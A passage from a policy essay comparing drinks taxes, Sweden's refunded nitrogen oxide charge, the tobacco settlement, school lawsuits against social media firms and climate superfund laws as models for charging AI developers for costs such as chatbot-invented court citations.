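The duty gives developers a reason to change their products, which a flat fee per token doesn't. But once a developer has met the standard, the duty gives it no reason to make a mark that survives translation or a model that invents fewer court decisions. The phrase "technically feasible", which appears in both laws, also lets companies argue that a better mark for text isn't possible yet. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the trade groups TechNet and the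 Computer and Communications Industry Association made a similar point against AB 853, calling watermarking immature. That objection is stronger for text than for images.

Marks might be more valuable for the lawsuits and fee schemes they could support. A school would have to prove which company's model wrote a text before it could sue, and a watermark that only OpenAI's key can reveal shows that the model was OpenAI's. Marks would also give courts a better minimum count of AI-drafted filings than today's detectors do, and a fee scheme could use that count to divide costs among developers. The count would not show how many of those filings people would have made without AI.

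## Drinks taxes and Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge: when a tax changes the product

A company that already meets a marking rule gains nothing by exceeding it. A tax can reward every further improvement, but only if the improvement lowers the company's tax bill. Whether it does depends on the tax base, the quantity the government taxes. Britain and Philadelphia started taxing soft drinks within 15 months of each other, but only Britain's tax gave manufacturers a reason to take sugar out of their drinks. Sweden had gone further in 1992, when it began charging operators of large boilers for the nitrogen oxides that instruments measured in their chimneys.

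### Britain's levy and the five-gram line

The British government announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and began collecting it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers paid 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml, 18p on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on drinks with less. The levy exempted pure fruit juice, milk-based drinks and small producers.

Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tracked drinks on supermarket websites from September 2015 to February 2019. Before the announcement, 51.7% of the drinks the levy could cover had more than 5 grams of sugar. By February 2019 only 15.4% did, which was 33.8 percentage points lower than if the earlier trend had continued. More than half of this difference appeared before anyone owed tax. The share was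 19.5 points below the trend 50 days before the levy began, and 30.7 points below it 50 days after. A company that wanted to avoid the tax from the first day had to change its recipe in advance, and it had two years to do so.

The levy applied to the whole country, so there was no untaxed region to compare with. Scarborough and colleagues used the exempt juices and milk drinks as a comparison and concluded that little had changed among them. But the share of those drinks above 5 grams also ended up 7.9 points below its trend. Even if the share among taxed drinks would have fallen that much without the levy, about 26 points of its fall remain.

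The study also counted products rather than sales. According to sales figures in HMRC and HM Treasury's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy consultation* (2025), the average sugar content of drinks within the levy's scope fell from 3.8 grams per 100 ml in 2015 to 2.1 grams in 2020. Over roughly the same years, a voluntary programme cut sugar by about 15% in breakfast cereals and 7% in ice cream.

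The price of the most heavily taxed drinks rose by 7.5p a litre, only 31% of the tax, while drinks in the middle band became cheaper and untaxed ones slightly more expensive. A year after the levy began, households were buying 43% less sugar in the highest-taxed drinks than expected, but slightly more soft drink overall, according to *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households*. In *Soft Drinks Bottling Line*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, attributes nearly 80% of the levy's reduction in sugar to new recipes and the rest to people switching to other drinks.

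The levy's weakness is that its rates go up in steps. Under the original rates, a company that cut a drink's sugar from 5.3 to 4.9 grams per 100ml saved 18p a litre, while a cut from 10.6 to 8.4 grams, more than five times as large, saved nothing. Many companies therefore aimed just below the 5-gram threshold, which the tax authority itself says became a "target". Drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams made up 2% of the soft drink that households bought before the levy and about 10% afterwards.

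In January 2028 the government will lower the threshold to 4.5 grams and extend the levy to milk-based drinks. The IFS expects these changes to reduce purchases by only 0.3 calories per person per day, compared with 18 for the original levy, partly because companies can escape the tax again by removing another half a gram. A tax of 0.25p per gram of sugar would avoid this problem. It would cost the 10.6-gram drink about as much as the original levy did, but cutting the sugar to 8.4 grams would save the company 5.5p a litre.

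### Philadelphia taxed the volume

Philadelphia has charged distributors 1.5 cents per ounce of sweetened drink since January 2017, whether the sweetener is sugar or a calorie-free substitute. That adds $1.01 to a two-litre bottle, which used to cost $1.56 on average. The mayor mainly wanted to raise money for things like nursery education.

*The Impact of Soda Taxes* (Seiler, Tuchman and Yao, 2020) compared 357 shops in the city with shops at least six miles outside it. Shops in the city passed on 97% of the tax, which raised prices by 34%. Their sales of taxed drinks fell by 46%, but increased sales at shops up to six miles beyond the border offset more than half of that, so the net fall was 22%. Sugar purchases fell by about 15%. That is less than the fall in volume, as one would expect if people gave up diet drinks too, but the difference could be due to chance.

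Estimates of how far cross-border shopping offset the fall in the city's sales depend on which shops researchers count. Roberto and colleagues found in 2019 that sales in the city had fallen by 1.3 billion ounces and sales just outside it in Pennsylvania had risen by 308 million, as *Effectiveness of implemented global dietary interventions* reports. The rise offset only about a quarter of the fall, but they counted shops within three miles of the city and left out New Jersey, just across the river. *Impact of soda tax on beverage price, sale, purchase, and consumption* lists estimates of the fall in the city's sales ranging from 8% to 50%, depending partly on the comparison area.

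Shopping outside the city also reduced the tax's revenue. The city expected $92 million in the first year and collected $79 million. The mayor originally wanted 3 cents an ounce, but Seiler and colleagues estimate that this would have raised 70% less than the lower rate the city adopted, because many more people would have shopped elsewhere.

The tax gave manufacturers no reason to change their recipes. A company that removed half the sugar from its lemonade would still owe 1.5 cents an ounce. The tax also didn't make diet drinks cheaper relative to sugared ones. In the city's independent shops, the price of sugared drinks rose by 2.0 cents an ounce and that of artificially sweetened ones by 2.2 cents, according to *Association of a Sweetened Beverage Tax With Purchases of Beverages*. Yet the tax was much heavier than Britain's, at about 35% of the average price. Britain's top rate was about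 10% of the average price of the drinks it applied to.

Philadelphia's tax base gave companies nothing to gain from reformulating, but a sugar-based tax might not have changed much there either. The comparison with Britain is imperfect because Philadelphia has 1.5 million people and Britain has more than 60 million. A national brand probably wouldn't develop a new recipe for one city even if the tax rewarded it.

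### Taxing a fault instead of a token

A tax on tokens would be a volume tax like Philadelphia's, because a developer would owe the same for a careful answer as for a careless one of equal length. Taxing the harmful attribute instead would require measuring a fault in the product. A good candidate is how often a chatbot makes up court decisions. A testing body could give every chatbot the same few thousand legal drafting tasks and look up each citation.

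Suppose two chatbots each draft a million court documents a year. One makes up four citations per 100 documents and the other makes up one. If each invented citation costs other people $50 to find and deal with, and developers are charged that amount, the first developer would pay $2 million a year and the second $500,000. The first could save $1.5 million a year by matching the second's error rate, whereas under a token tax it would save nothing by doing so.

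Calculating such a charge requires the number of documents as well as the rate of invention, just as calculating Britain's levy requires the number of litres as well as the sugar content. A drinks company knows how many litres it sells, but an AI developer would have to estimate from a sample of conversations how many produced a document for a court. Users might reasonably object to anyone reading their conversations for tax purposes.

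Britain's experience suggests charging developers for each invented citation instead of setting a pass mark. If the pass mark were two invented citations per 100 documents, a developer whose model averaged 2.1 would improve it slightly and stop, and one whose model averaged ten might not try. Britain's experience also suggests announcing the charge well before collecting it, though AI developers would probably need less than the two years Britain gave drinks companies, since they release new models every few months.

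Sugar is unusually easy to tax because a drink contains the same amount in a laboratory as in a shop. Developers could train a chatbot for its test, so testers would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them often. A test of citations would also miss padded arguments and hopeless claims.

A local AI charge could drive even more buyers to sellers outside the area than Philadelphia's drinks tax did, because people can switch to a cheaper chatbot by opening another website instead of driving to another town.

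### How Sweden's refund works

Burning fuel produces nitrogen oxides, which acidify lakes and damage people's lungs. A boiler's emissions depend in complicated ways on its temperature, air supply and other settings, so officials can't calculate them from the amount of fuel and have to measure them in the chimney. In 1992 Sweden introduced a charge of SEK 40 per kilogram emitted for boilers that produced more than 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of useful energy a year. It lowered the threshold to 25 GWh in 1997 and raised the charge to SEK 50 per kilogram in 2008.

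The government keeps almost none of the money. After deducting its administrative costs, it returns the rest to the same plants in proportion to the energy they produce. The Swedish EPA's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), from the country's environmental protection agency, gives the figures for 2024. The plants emitted 11,453 tonnes, the charge came to SEK 573 million, and the refund was SEK 8.61 for each megawatt-hour (MWh). For any plant, then,

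net payment = 50 × kilograms emitted − 8.61 × MWh produced.

Two invented plants, each producing 100,000 MWh a year, show who gains at those rates.

| | Cleaner plant | Dirtier plant |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per MWh | 0.10 kg | 0.25 kg |
| Total emissions | 10,000 kg | 25,000 kg |
| Charge | SEK 500,000 | SEK 1,250,000 |
| Refund | SEK 861,000 | SEK 861,000 |
| Result | gains SEK 361,000 | pays SEK 389,000 |

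A plant breaks even when it emits about 0.172 kg of nitrogen oxides per MWh, close to the average of 0.176. In 2024, 113 boilers and other units made a net gain and 302 made a net payment. Power stations, waste incinerators and chemical plants gained as groups, while the pulp and paper industry paid a net SEK 43 million.

The refund barely weakens the incentive to cut emissions. If the dirtier plant cuts its emissions by 1,000 kg, its charge falls by SEK 50,000. The total refunded to all plants also falls by SEK 50,000, but this plant produces only 0.15% of the energy, so its own refund falls by just SEK 77 and it keeps the other SEK 49,923. The shampoo maker in the packaging example, by contrast, kept only 0.1% of what its better bottle saved.

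Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010), in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, put this in general terms. If *t* is the charge per kilogram and *s* is the plant's share of all the energy produced, it pays the plant to cut emissions until the next kilogram costs

*t* × (1 − *s*).

With many small plants, *s* is close to zero, so the incentive is nearly the same as under an ordinary tax. The largest share any owner ever had was 12%, which would still leave 88% of the incentive.

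Sweden chose the refund because monitoring was too expensive for small boilers, and taxing only the large ones would have put them at a disadvantage. Returning the money also weakened the industry's opposition, so the government could set a high rate. France introduced a nitrogen oxide charge in 1990 at about 1% of the Swedish rate, without continuous monitoring, and researchers found no measurable effect on emissions.

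### What the charge achieved and what it cost

Swedish plants responded quickly. The share reporting some method of reducing nitrogen oxides rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% in 1993. According to the Swedish EPA, emissions per MWh fell by about a third, from 0.409 kg in 1992 to 0.268 kg in 1995, and by 2024 they were about 57% lower than in 1992. Most of the reduction came early. Progress stalled in the 2010s, and emissions per MWh have risen slightly since 2020.

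The charge did not cause all of the reduction, because Sweden had also set emission limits for individual plants in 1988, and newer plants tend to be cleaner. In a survey of 114 plants, the operators said they would not have taken 47% of their reduction measures without the charge, and that they had taken 22% mainly to meet the limits and 31% mainly for other reasons. But in a later check of 73 plants, emissions were on average 40% below the legal limits, which is hard to explain if the limits caused most of the reduction.

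Another piece of evidence is that emissions outside the charge have fallen less. Nitrogen oxides from combustion in Swedish industry have halved since 1990, while those from industrial processes, which the charge doesn't cover, have fallen by about 18%. Most of these process emissions come from boilers in which pulp mills burn their waste liquor. Those boilers may be harder to clean up, but the Swedish EPA thinks the lack of an incentive is part of the reason for the smaller fall, and the government said in 2024 that it would bring the boilers into the system.

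About a third of the early reductions cost the plants almost nothing. Once operators could see their emissions continuously, they found they could lower them by adjusting the combustion. The measurement was expensive, though. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report a cost of SEK 140,000 to 193,000 per plant per year in the 1990s, around 20% of the total cost of the policy. The charge on a boiler at today's lower size limit with average emissions would be about SEK 220,000 a year before the refund, so measuring could cost nearly as much as the charge.

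The total cost was SEK 25 to 40 per kilogram of nitrogen oxides avoided. To conclude that this was worthwhile, Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner had to assume that avoiding a kilogram was worth at least the SEK 40 charge. So the charge reduced emissions even though nobody had first established the exact marginal external cost, but that doesn't show whether the rate was right.

Reducing nitrogen oxides often increased emissions of carbon monoxide, ammonia and other gases, and the harm from these made up about 23% of the total cost. A charge on made-up citations could have a similar side effect. A chatbot that never cites anything would get a perfect score, so the test would also have to count how many relevant, genuine decisions the chatbot found.

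### A refund for AI developers

A Swedish-style refund could answer one of the main objections to an AI charge, that it would make legal help more expensive for people who can't afford a lawyer. If developers got the revenue back in proportion to the number of documents their products drafted, the average cost of drafting a document would hardly change, but developers whose products made up more citations per document than average would still pay more than they got back.

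The refund depends, however, on the plants all producing the same thing, useful energy, and on each plant being small. AI developers sell many different services, so a refund would have to be limited to a narrow market such as legal drafting. A refund per token would reward developers for longer answers.

The leading developers are also few and large, so refunds would weaken their incentive to improve. In the example with two chatbots, the charges total $2.5 million, and each developer gets back half, or $1.25 million. If the developer with the worse chatbot prevents 10,000 invented citations, its charge falls by $500,000, but its refund falls by $250,000 because it has half the market. A developer's improvements would not reduce its refund if the government set the refund per document in advance, but the government would then have to cover any shortfall.

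A full refund also leaves nothing for the courts. The dirtier companies pay the cleaner ones, and the industry as a whole pays only for administration. Because the refund rewards output, it also does nothing to reduce the number of filings. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner similarly criticize the Swedish charge for leaving energy from combustion cheaper than it should be. The Swedish EPA has proposed returning only 60% of the money, according to *Yttrande över Naturvårdsverkets rapport Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, an opinion from Regelrådet, the council that reviews new Swedish regulations. With the same split in the AI example, $1 million of the $2.5 million could go to courts if the law provided for it.

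### Making it expensive not to measure

Swedish plants may use their own measurements only if their equipment meets official standards. When a plant lacks such measurements for up to 1,440 hours a year, the Swedish Code of Statutes' *The Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (1990) lets it count one and a half times what it emitted under comparable conditions. Beyond that, the law assumes 0.25 grams of nitrogen oxides for every megajoule of fuel. The average plant emitted 0.099 grams per megajoule in 1992 and 0.060 grams in 2000, so the default was about two and a half times the average in 1992 and about four times in 2000.

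The default would cost the dirtier plant in the table far more than monitoring. If 90% of the energy in its fuel becomes useful, the plant burns 400 million megajoules of fuel a year. Under the default, it would be charged for 100,000 kg of emissions instead of 25,000 kg, which would raise the charge from SEK 1.25 million to SEK 5 million. Monitoring would cost SEK 193,000 and avoid that SEK 3.75 million increase.

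Nearly all plants measure their nitrogen oxide emissions. In 2024, only about 79 of the 11,453 tonnes recorded were calculated from default values instead of measured. The unit with the highest recorded emissions per MWh used the default all year, and its real emissions may well have been much lower.

A plant that measures its own pollution has an incentive to report too little. According to the Swedish EPA's *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*, an accredited laboratory must check each plant's instruments at least once a year. The agency also audits plants and can correct their charges up to six years back. In 2018 it rejected several companies' measurements, and the substitute figures noticeably raised the national total.

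For AI, a default could apply to any developer that didn't submit its chatbot for testing. If the default were ten made-up citations per 100 documents, the better developer in the earlier example would owe $5 million untested and $500,000 tested. It would pay for the test as long as the test cost less than $4.5 million. The default would have to be worse than almost any real product, since a developer whose chatbot was worse would save money by avoiding the test.

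The authority would also need a figure to multiply the default by, even when a developer did not report how people used its chatbot. Sweden uses the amount of fuel, and the closest equivalent for AI is tokens. The authority could assume that a high fixed share of a developer's tokens went into court documents, and let the developer prove otherwise. Developers that did not measure would then pay a penalty based on their token count, while those that did would pay for the fault itself.

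Small developers would need some protection, because a test costs about the same for a product with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Sweden exempts boilers that produce less than 25 GWh a year, and Britain's levy exempts companies that make less than a million litres a year. A default wouldn't cover downloadable models, because no company counts their tokens.

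## Tobacco, social media and climate damage: public bodies recovering costs from an industry

Sweden can bill each plant for its own nitrogen oxides because instruments measure them in the chimney. In the late 1990s, American states got tobacco companies to promise them about $250 billion over 25 years for the cost of smoking, even though no instrument can show which company's cigarettes made a smoker ill. Courts and schools that wanted AI developers to pay would also need a way to recover costs without tracing each one to a company, since they seldom know which company's model wrote a document.

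### The states' claim against tobacco

Smokers had sued cigarette companies for decades without winning any money. In 1995 Mississippi sued for its own costs under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and other states followed. A state could rely on statistics about how much more smokers cost than similar non-smokers, so it didn't have to find out what had made any particular patient ill. For example, if a smoker costs Medicaid $3,000 a year, a similar non-smoker costs $2,500, and the programme covers 100,000 smokers, then smoking costs it $50 million a year.

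A state also had to show that the companies had done something wrong, such as hiding the risks, and that this wrongdoing had caused the costs. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, object that the states claimed the costs of all smoking, as if nobody would have smoked had the companies been honest. If honesty would have reduced smoking by 30%, the claim in the example should be $15 million. A court that billed AI developers for every AI-drafted complaint would make the same mistake, because it would include complaints that would have been filed even if the developers had done nothing wrong.

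The states also ignored what smoking saved them. Viscusi had estimated that each pack sold in 1995 added 58 cents to the country's medical bills but saved $1.26 in pensions and 24 cents in nursing home care, because smokers die younger. After lost taxes and some smaller items, his estimate was a net saving of 32 cents a pack. Mississippi called this reasoning "ghoulish" before the companies had used it. An AI developer sued by a school district would probably ask for a similar deduction for the hours that teachers save by planning lessons with a chatbot. That request would be much harder to dismiss as indecent, because it doesn't count early deaths as savings.

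No jury ruled on the states' statistics. Four states settled separately for $36.8 billion, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the industry. The states divided the money partly by bargaining. New York and California each got 13% of it, although New York had 15% of the medical costs and California less than 9%. Alabama, which had never sued, got a slightly larger share of the money than its share of the costs.

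### Payments that follow current sales

If a company owes a fixed $1 billion for past misconduct, the debt is the same however many cigarettes it sells, so its most profitable price doesn't change and its shareholders bear the loss. But the tobacco companies' annual payments fall when cigarette sales fall. Viscusi and Hersch put the charge at 33 cents a pack, or 40 cents with the four separate settlements included. This adds to the cost of selling each pack, which gives the company a reason to raise its price. The settlement therefore works like an excise tax, a tax on each unit of a product, and smokers, including those the companies allegedly deceived, pay most of it.

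The tobacco companies split the annual bill according to their current sales, although past sales are a better guide to who caused the states' past costs. Philip Morris, with about half the market, would owe about $4 billion of an $8 billion payment. In California's 1980 DES case, by contrast, each drug maker's share depended on its past sales of the drug that had caused the harm.

Prices seem to have risen by more than the payments. According to Newswise, Ford and Fowler estimated that a charge of 34 cents a pack raised prices by roughly 50 cents, a pass-through of nearly 150%. This can happen when a few companies dominate a market and expect each other to raise prices too, but not in the simple competitive market described at the start. *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies* also attributes the price increases to the settlement's payment structure and the industry's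 market structure.

Higher prices reduce smoking. Viscusi and Hersch cite estimates that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette sales by 4% to 7%. But the charge gives companies no reason to make a less harmful product, because they would owe the same amount even on a completely safe cigarette. In that respect it resembles Philadelphia's drinks tax.

A company that started selling cigarettes in 1999 could not have taken part in the industry's earlier deception. But to receive their settlement money, states had to pass laws that made newcomers pay the same amount per pack as the companies that had settled. A newcomer could ask for a refund after 25 years if it proved it had done nothing wrong. Without these laws, newcomers could have undercut the companies that had settled. Even with them, the market share of small companies outside the established five grew from about 1% in 1998 to nearly 12% in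 2005, though part of that growth came from discount brands that one of the big companies had sold off.

A similar settlement with AI companies could charge every developer the same amount per token, including developers founded after the costs arose. Large developers might well prefer this to a fixed debt, because they could pass most of the charge on to customers and new competitors would have to pay it too.

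### Where the tobacco money went

The settlement let states spend the money however they liked. Of the $56 billion they allocated between 2000 and 2005, only 3.5% went to tobacco control, according to figures from the US Government Accountability Office that Viscusi and Hersch reproduce. About 30% went to health programmes, many of them unrelated to smoking, and 23% covered budget shortfalls. Kentucky set aside half its money for economic assistance to tobacco farmers.

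The payments also gave states a financial interest in the tobacco companies' survival. By 2005, some states had raised $16 billion in cash by selling investors the right to future payments. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion in a separate case, and the company needed a $12 billion bond to appeal. Bonds backed by the settlement lost 20% of their value. New York could sell its own settlement-backed bonds only after promising to make up any shortfall from taxes. A state that funded its courts from a charge on AI sales could likewise gain a financial interest in people continuing to use chatbots to write lawsuits.

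### School districts against social media companies

The closest precedent for schools is a set of lawsuits over social media. More than 1,600 American school districts have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026). The districts say the companies deliberately designed addictive products, and that schools have had to pay for counselling and deal with disruption as a result. *California school districts seek money, changes to social media apps in lawsuits* (Sanganeria, 2026) reports that Californian districts, including Los Angeles Unified, want changes to the apps as well as money.

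The districts rely on two legal theories, negligence and public nuisance. To prove negligence, they have to show that the companies failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the districts a loss. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a clean river, and a court can order whoever caused it to pay to repair the harm. EdSurge's *Lawsuits Test New Legal Theories About What Causes Social Media Addiction* (2026) explains that the districts count the diversion of money from teaching to pupils' mental health as part of the nuisance.

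The federal judge in charge of the cases picked Breathitt County, a rural district in Kentucky with fewer than 2,000 pupils, for an early test trial. The companies asked her to rule in their favour without a trial, and she refused in February 2026.

Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), shows how much a district can recover without tracing each harm. Under Kentucky law, a company's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, though not necessarily the main cause, and a jury may infer this from circumstantial evidence. Breathitt needed evidence about each company's platform, and the judge found that it had enough, but it didn't have to show which app had made which pupil anxious. Nippon's suit against OpenAI, by contrast, depends on one woman's conversations.

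Federal law makes the districts' task harder. Section 230, a 1996 statute, largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects much of what the companies themselves publish. The judge had therefore already excluded many of the features that people call addictive, including endless feeds, notification timing and the algorithms that choose what users see. The districts can still sue over weak age checks and parental controls, the lack of tools for limiting screen time, and accounts that are hard to delete. If all the features together cost a district $1 million and the excluded ones caused 60% of that, the companies should owe only $400,000, but there is no obvious way to measure the excluded features' share.

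AI developers may get less protection from Section 230, because their own models write the text, though courts have yet to settle this. A school district would still have to name something wrong with the product, and a chatbot's ability to write essays probably isn't enough. The experiment with Turkish pupils would help a district more, because it traced their worse exam results to the chatbot's design.

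The social media companies also argued that Breathitt had sued too late. Kentucky allows one year for negligence claims and five for public nuisance, and the district had installed software to block social media by 2016. The judge replied that knowing about trouble with social media isn't the same as knowing about design defects, and that the companies had no evidence the district knew about the defects. Schools that sue over AI may find it harder to argue that they didn't know, because it was obvious within weeks of ChatGPT's release that pupils could use it for homework.

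### Putting a price on lost time

Most of the damages Breathitt wanted were for "lost time". Its superintendent testified that from 2017 he had spent about 20% of his working hours on social media. At an assumed salary of $150,000, that is worth $30,000 a year. If 150 teachers earning $50,000 each lost 3% of their time, that would add $225,000 a year. Over five years, the total would be almost $1.3 million.

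The companies objected that Kentucky law doesn't recognise lost time as damage, and that the district's calculations were unsound. The first objection has some force, because the district would have paid the same salaries without social media. But a teacher who spends an hour on an online quarrel can't spend it teaching, and the district has paid for that hour. Most of AI's costs to schools are also hours of salaried staff time, so whether courts accept this kind of loss matters a great deal.

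Staff estimates of the time they lost are weak evidence. Few people record such hours, and a teacher who knows that the district is suing may overestimate them. The superintendent would also have spent some of that time on pupils' quarrels without social media. A district that wants to recover costs from AI developers would do better to start logging the hours its staff spend on schoolwork suspected of being AI-generated, and to compare the total with its records of misconduct cases from before ChatGPT.

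Breathitt also wanted money to remedy the nuisance, mainly through mental health services for pupils. The companies replied that this money would compensate for the pupils' injuries, not the district's.

The same objection has defeated districts in California's state courts. In June 2024 a Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, dismissed claims by four districts. Insurance Journal (2024) reported her reasoning that a school district doesn't become addicted itself and that its pupils' addiction doesn't physically injure it. In November 2026 an appeal court refused to revive the claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Federal and state judges in California have therefore reached different conclusions on much the same facts, though they did not all apply the same state's law.

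A school district's losses from AI-written homework are more direct. The school receives the essay and pays someone to investigate it, whether or not the pupil was harmed. But the pupil chose to cheat, and a developer would argue that this choice caused the loss.

### What the companies agreed to pay

No jury has yet decided a school district's claim. All four companies settled with Breathitt in May 2026, a few weeks before the trial. They paid a total of $27 million, or more than $13,500 per pupil, about twenty times the value of the lost time in the example above. Part of the difference may reflect the cost of the mental health plan, but the companies also had good reason to avoid a verdict that every other district could cite.

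The companies also did not divide the bill by market share. Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube only about $2 million, although the court's order quotes testimony that keeping children off YouTube was teachers' "biggest challenge". The amounts probably depended more on bargaining and each company's view of its chances in court.

In November, YouTube reached a provisional agreement to pay school districts around $3 billion, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026). The agreement depends on a majority of the districts signing. If 1,600 districts shared the money equally, each would get about $1.9 million, close to what YouTube paid Breathitt, though many have far more pupils than Breathitt. The other three companies are due to go to trial in February 2027 over a claim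 by a district in Tucson, Arizona, with about 40,000 pupils.

States have won larger sums. Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to settle with 48 states, and New Mexico, which went to trial instead, won a $375 million penalty, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). A judge then ordered Meta to pay New Mexico another $567 million, most of which must go to treatment for young people, according to NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). New Mexico therefore has less freedom in how it spends that money than states had under the tobacco settlement.

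These cases also forced changes to the products. Meta's deal with the states includes a two-hour daily limit on scrolling for teenagers, and the New Mexico judge ordered restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots. Such terms can reduce future harm even when the money covers only past costs.

By contrast, Breathitt gave up future claims in its agreement with Google, which owns YouTube. Boninger obtained a copy and found that the waiver covers pupils' use of a long list of Google products, including Gemini for Education, an AI product that had nothing to do with the lawsuit. If Gemini takes up thousands of hours of Breathitt's teachers' time in the future, the district has probably already given up its right to sue in exchange for part of a $2 million payment. Boninger advises other districts to refuse such terms, but that may be hard for a district that needs the money now.

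### Charging for past emissions

Legislatures can also recover costs without suing anyone. In 2024 Vermont passed the first climate "superfund" law, named after the 1980 federal programme that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. The Vermont law makes fossil fuel companies strictly liable, whether or not they were careless. According to *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024), a company is liable if it was responsible for more than about a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over a period of decades, and each liable company pays a share of the state's climate costs in proportion to its emissions.

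If the liable companies together had caused 200 billion tonnes of emissions and one had caused 10 billion, that company would pay 5% of the state's total charge. New York's version of the law set the total at $75 billion over 25 years, or $3 billion a year, so the company would owe $150 million a year.

The threshold creates a cliff, as Britain's drinks levy did. A company with 1.01 billion tonnes owes money for all of them, while one with 0.99 billion owes nothing. Drinks makers could get below the levy's threshold by changing their recipes, but an oil company can't reduce the amount it sold in 2005.

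Federal courts have blocked New York's law. On 31 August 2026 a judge held that the federal Clean Air Act and the federal government's power over foreign affairs override it (Jones, *Climate Superfund Ruling Tests State Laws*, 2026). A second judge reached the same conclusion on 23 September and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law (Jones, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*, 2026). Neither ruling binds a court in Vermont, but the same federal appeals court covers both states, so an appeal by New York could also decide whether Vermont's law survives. According to Law360's *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights*, a coming Supreme Court decision on climate lawsuits may matter more than the New York rulings.

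The courts didn't find that the state had miscalculated its costs or the companies' shares. Those calculations are easier for climate than for almost any other harm, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emitted it, and records of coal, oil and gas production go back many decades. Even so, Vermont had to hire consultants to work out who was liable and for how much.

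### The AI superfund proposal

Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposed in October 2024 that states use Vermont's law as a model for AI. He was thinking mainly of large social harms such as cyberattacks and unemployment. If AI made attacks more common, developers would pay part of the state's recovery costs. Large companies that quickly replaced workers with AI would help pay for retraining and support.

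Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than people expect, because a few companies dominate the market. He also argues that developers shouldn't avoid paying by blaming users. A carmaker is liable for a defective car, though not for a crash that a driver causes, and Frazier would treat a model that people can easily misuse as defective. But he admits that the scheme works only if states can determine each company's share fairly and accurately, which he calls "a big if".

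That condition fails at the first step for the costs to courts and schools, because AI output has no equivalent of the tonne of carbon dioxide. Most tokens never reach an institution, so a company's share of tokens is a poor measure of its share of the harm. The number of users, which Frazier mentions as a sign of a model's influence, is also a poor measure, because some AI companies mostly serve programmers and others mostly serve students, so they burden different institutions.

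The record is also incomplete and goes back only to late 2022. Few courts or schools recorded which filings or essays involved AI, and developers' logs are private and may not survive. Researchers could compare smokers with people who had never smoked, but they have no such comparison group for AI. A state would therefore struggle to establish the total cost, let alone divide it among developers.

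Past AI output is also a poor guide to present harm. Carbon dioxide from 1990 is still in the air, but a complaint that a chatbot drafted in 2023 stops costing the court anything once the case is over. Frazier's list of the companies behind the leading models in 2024 named Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It didn't include Anthropic, which by November 2026 had reported more than 5,000 flaws to open-source projects. A superfund based on sales up to 2024 would charge the wrong companies for the project maintainers' current workload.

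An AI superfund could face one fewer legal obstacle than New York's climate law, because no federal statute regulates AI as thoroughly as the Clean Air Act regulates emissions, though Congress could pass one. But developers would have the complaint Frazier expected from oil companies, that the state was punishing them for conduct that was legal at the time.

### Paying for the past and paying for the present

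One advantage of billing developers for past output, rather than taxing current use, is that the bill would fall mostly on shareholders, like the fixed $1 billion debt in the tobacco example. A tenant who needs a chatbot to answer an eviction notice would pay no more than before. The state can also wait to set the bill until it knows what the harm cost.

But such a bill does nothing to improve today's products. If one developer had sold 80% of all tokens up to 2025 and a rival had sold the other 20%, the superfund would charge the first four times as much as the second, even if only the first had since stopped its model from inventing court decisions. Neither could do anything to reduce its bill.

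Developers might behave better now if they expected a bill later, but the incentive would be weak. Suppose a developer with 30% of the market could spare courts $10 million by improving its model. If a future superfund divided costs by output, the developer would save only its 30% share, or $3 million. If it sees a one-in-five chance that such a law will take effect, with payment due in ten years, that saving is worth about $370,000 today at 5% interest. The developer would make the improvement only if it cost less than that.

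A legislature could strengthen the incentive by announcing in advance that it would divide the costs among developers according to the harm each product did, as measured by regular tests, instead of by output. The developer would then keep the whole $10 million saving, worth about $1.2 million today on the same assumptions. The saving would be worth more today if the state collected the money every year.

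## The token tax bill and other proposals to tax AI

A superfund would charge AI developers for what they sold years ago, while most 2026 proposals from members of Congress would tax what AI companies sell, own or consume now. Of these, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced on 6 August, comes closest to a charge on AI output. It is meant to pay for new jobs if AI destroys existing ones, and it does nothing specific for the courts and schools that have to deal with AI-written work.

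### Two calculations for one tax

Under the bill, a large AI company would pay the higher of two amounts each year. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% of the value of the company's tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies. Both rates would rise once unemployment goes above 5%. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA, the bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none.

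The second calculation is a safeguard. Casar said that without it, companies might avoid the tax by changing what they call a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

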